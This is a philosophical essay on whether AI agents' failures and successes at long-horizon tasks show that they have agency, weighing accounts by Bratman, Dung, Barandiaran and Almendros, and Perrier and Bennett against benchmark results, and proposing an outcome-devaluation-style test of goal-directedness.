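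AI agents sometimes break these norms on long tasks. The shopping agent that found a cancelled order's total and then went back to the video games abandoned an intention before carrying it out. The agent that tried the same dead web address three times held on to an intention for too long.

Such failures show that a model is a poor planner, but Bratman's theory is about one sophisticated kind of agency and doesn't imply that a creature without plans never acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes several levels of action, and places purposeful activity below the "full-blooded" human agency that Bratman and others try to explain.

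Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats planning as one of five dimensions of agency, along with goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help) and intentionality (acting for reasons). The further ahead a system can plan, the higher it scores on planning. But a system needs only a minimal degree of goal-directedness to count as an agent. It must seek certain states in many different situations and try to maintain them when something disturbs them. Bacteria meet this condition because they reliably avoid harmful substances.

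On this account, a system that can pursue a goal for only ten minutes has less agency than an otherwise similar system that can do so for a year, but it still has some. Chai and Railton likewise attribute limited agency to a sponge larva, which has only the beginnings of a nervous system and can't plan, but swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle.

Any minimum length of pursuit that a defender of the argument might require for real agency seems arbitrary. If the minimum were one hour at a 50% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been an agent on version 1.1 of METR's tasks, where its time horizon was 60 minutes, but not on the original tasks, where it was 59. If it were eight hours, models would have become agents in early 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. The models did not change in kind at either threshold. An eight-hour minimum would also exclude any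 insect that lives for only an afternoon.

METR's hours are also the wrong unit for such a minimum, because they measure how long a human takes to do the task. An agent that finishes a two-hour task in a few minutes has pursued the goal for only a few minutes.

Dung also expects long-term planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence in animals and AI systems. If so, poor planning is some evidence that a model is less intelligent than its exam scores suggest, which weakens the claim that it is fully intelligent and lacks only agency.

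### Failing to finish and failing to try

Many agents that fail at long tasks are still trying to complete them. Most agents that failed on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench were still working when their time ran out. Some of them may have been going in circles, but few had given up. Claude Fable 5.2 negotiated badly during its year running a simulated vending business, paying about 40% too much for its stock, but it was still trying to make a profit.

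Other failures look more like failures to pursue the goal, as when GPT-4o mini was supposed to run a business but waited from one day to the next, or when an agent's goal drifts. But these seem to be a minority, at most about one in six failures on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

Even a real failure to pursue a goal may not show that the ability is missing. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. A model can succeed without the competence, for instance because its training data contained the answers, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the competence. The same is true of people. In a well-known logic test, people do better when the problem is about catching underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers, but we don't conclude that they lack a more general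 ability to reason.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was partly a failure of this kind, since the score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the software handled the model's reasoning and history. The model could learn a game over many moves, but the original setup had made this very difficult.

If people could blame every failure on the conditions, no failure would ever count against a model. So this defence is convincing only when someone changes the conditions and the model improves, as happened with Sol.

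It can also be unclear what counts as a condition. Memory is part of a person's ability to pursue a goal, so a model's lack of it might be a defect in the agent itself. *Transforming Agency* compares a bare language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to recover the agency he lost through amnesia. Failing without notes reveals a weakness in the agent if the agent is the model alone, but if the agent is the whole system, including the notes, then testing the model without them removes part of the agent.

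The claim that models cannot pursue goals over long periods has also become much less plausible since early 2025. Models can now finish some software tasks that take a person a working week. If failure at such tasks had shown that models were not agents, success might seem to show that they now are.

### Would success at long tasks prove agency?

A payroll program can pay a company's staff every month for ten years without having a goal. If an employee's bank closes, the program has no other way to pay them. On Dung's account, how long the program runs is irrelevant, because it doesn't seek the same result by other means when circumstances change. Claude's port of Bun is much better evidence of goal-directedness. The port took only 11 days, but many tests failed along the way, and Claude had to respond to each failure differently.

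Barandiaran and Almendros's *Transforming Agency* sets three conditions for autonomous agency, a much harder standard that models would fail however well they performed.

An agent has to produce or maintain itself. A bacterium's metabolism makes the membrane that separates the bacterium from its surroundings, whereas engineers build a language model and keep it running. An agent's norms also have to come from its own needs. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad because of what they do to it. A language model's standards come from training targets that somebody else chose. Finally, an agent has to be the source of what it does. A hospital patient may benefit from everything a nurse does, but those are the nurse's actions. A model mostly responds to prompts, though less so when it runs in a scaffold.

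None of these conditions involves task length. A bacterium that swims towards sugar for a few seconds meets all three. An AI agent that ran a shop perfectly for a year would still not maintain itself or set its own norms. Vending-Bench has something like a survival condition, because the business closes if the agent can't pay its daily fee for ten days. But the designers chose that rule, and nothing happens to the model when the business closes.

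On this account, failure at long tasks is not evidence that models lack agency, because they would lack it even if they succeeded. Barandiaran and Almendros use "operation" for a process that an observer can interpret as serving some end, and "action" for what an agent does for its own purposes. In their terms, a model completes a long task through operations rather than actions.

Part of Barandiaran and Almendros's case that models have no norms of their own is now out of date. They argue that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it, but the agents that Duan and colleagues studied repaired about half of their own errors. Barandiaran and Almendros could still reply that the standards those agents applied came from training.

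Barandiaran and Almendros allow habits as well as metabolism to sustain an agent. For example, someone who identifies as a philosopher writes philosophy, which strengthens that identity. This is their answer to the objection that the requirement of self-maintenance is too strict because a person on life support can still write a book.

Time matters in this version of the condition because habits take time to form. An AI agent that kept its memories for months, and whose choices shaped what it later preferred, might come closer to meeting it than an agent that finished a week's work and started the next job from scratch. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility that digital systems could develop new forms of agency.

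Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, largely because the systems pursue objectives that designers set in advance. This reason is weak, because Chai and Railton count driverless taxis among AI agents, although the passenger chooses the destination and the taxi works out only how to get there. They add that people and other natural agents also form and change their final goals. This suggests only that a system with fixed goals has less agency than a person.

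Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. Such people may not be fully autonomous, but they are clearly agents. The comparison therefore suggests that AI systems lack full autonomy, which is a weaker claim than saying they lack basic agency.

### Is it the same agent throughout?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. They think anything with agency must first have a stable identity. An observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent throughout a run and from one run to the next. Its aims and actions must also be consistent. Humans meet these conditions by having one body and a unified mind, and companies meet them through the law.

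Perrier and Bennett identify four features of language models that make a stable identity difficult. A model retains nothing from one call to the next. Its output is partly random, so the same request can produce different answers. Small differences in wording can change its behaviour a lot. During a task, it learns about the world only through descriptions in tokens, which may leave something out.

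Scaffolds help, but Perrier and Bennett argue that they can't remove these problems. Stored notes are only more text for the model to read, and the model may still contradict them. If two agents run on the same model and share some notes, it is unclear whether they are really two agents or one.

Task length matters more for this argument than for Barandiaran and Almendros's. An agent that pursues one goal through a simulated year has shown considerable continuity. Perrier and Bennett wrote in February 2025 that a single contradictory token could unravel an entire plan, but the best models' year-long runs suggest these models can usually recover from small slips.

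However, one long run doesn't show that the next will be similar. On the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average but sold nothing in its worst run. Agents were more consistent on METR's tasks, where all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. This only partly answers Perrier and Bennett, because two runs can reach the same result by different plans.

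They consider the objection that identity doesn't matter if the system works. They reply that the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question, but that an unstable identity could have serious consequences in complex, high-stakes work. They recommend measuring how stable each system is. A tester could, for example, give an agent the same job in ten different wordings and check whether it pursued the same aim and followed the same rules each time. If a system did well, much of their objection would no longer apply to it, so their case works better as a warning about reliability than as proof that models can't be agents.

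### Judging agency by behaviour and function

Some philosophers think a system's behaviour can be enough to show that it has goals. According to Wong, Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we need to attribute them to make sense of what it does. For example, we can predict that a mouse will run from a cat by assuming the mouse is afraid, without knowing anything about its brain. Dung uses this test for minimal goal-directedness, and adds that the goals are real patterns in the behaviour rather than something that exists only in the observer's mind.

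The best agents on long tasks pass this test fairly easily. To predict what GPT-6 Astra will do when a supplier goes out of business, it helps much more to know that the model is trying to make money than to know the values of its billions of weights.

On other accounts, agency depends on how a system works as well as what it does. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their "instrumental value", meaning their usefulness as steps towards a goal. They think many language-model agents arguably qualify. To have desires, on Butlin's account, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and develop a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents don't meet this standard because they get their goals from designers.

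Dung argues against requiring agents to have a living body. If only biological systems could be agents, an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a person would not be an agent, which Dung finds implausible. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that accounts based on function can't distinguish real agency from mere digital processing.

Wong thinks each approach needs the other. People who look for a particular internal structure may mistake a feature of familiar agents for a requirement of agency, while those who look only at behaviour may attribute agency too widely. In a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel, people attributed agency even to simple shapes moving on a screen. Wong argues that if we found no plausible mechanism behind a system's behaviour, we would stop calling it an agent, however convincing the behaviour was.

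The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Millière and Buckner explain that language models differ from this machine because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Long tasks make lookup an even less plausible explanation of their behaviour, since nobody could have stored the right response to every possible sequence of failed tests and late deliveries.

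Behaviour and function are more useful than self-maintenance for explaining why an agent finished a job or failed at it, because they help predict what the system will do next. Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions matter more to the question of whether anything can be good or bad for the system itself.

### What the length of a task can show

Failure at long tasks does not establish that a system lacks agency. It can show that the system plans badly, fails to monitor itself or loses track of its goal, each of which reduces its agency on some accounts. Success at long tasks can show that a system is able to plan, monitor itself and keep track of its goal, but not that it meets every condition for agency philosophers have proposed.

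| Account | What failure at long tasks can show | What success at long tasks can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Poor planning, if the agent dropped its plans or held on to them for too long | Some ability to plan, if the agent had to settle things in advance |
| Dung | Less agency on the planning dimension | More agency on the planning dimension, but not that the system acts for reasons |
| *Transforming Agency* | Nothing about autonomous agency | Nothing, unless the system also maintains itself and sets its own norms |
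| Perrier and Bennett | Possibly a lack of continuity or consistency | Continuity during that run, but not from one run to the next |

Task length is a crude measure of agency, even on accounts that give it a role. Long tasks are informative mainly because more goes wrong in them, and how an agent responds to a setback is better evidence of its goals than how many hours it works.

Psychologists don't need a long task to test whether an animal is pursuing a goal. Dung cites outcome devaluation experiments, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing. The rat can then press the lever again, but no food comes out, so it can't learn anything new from the result. A rat that presses less than before had been pressing to get the food, while one that presses as much as ever was acting out of habit.

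A similar test for an AI agent would be to tell it, halfway through a project, that the client no longer wants one part of the work. An agent pursuing the client's goal should drop the steps that served only that part and continue with the rest. The test would take a few minutes and could reveal goal-directed behaviour in an agent that fails every long task, or a lack of it in one that passes them all.
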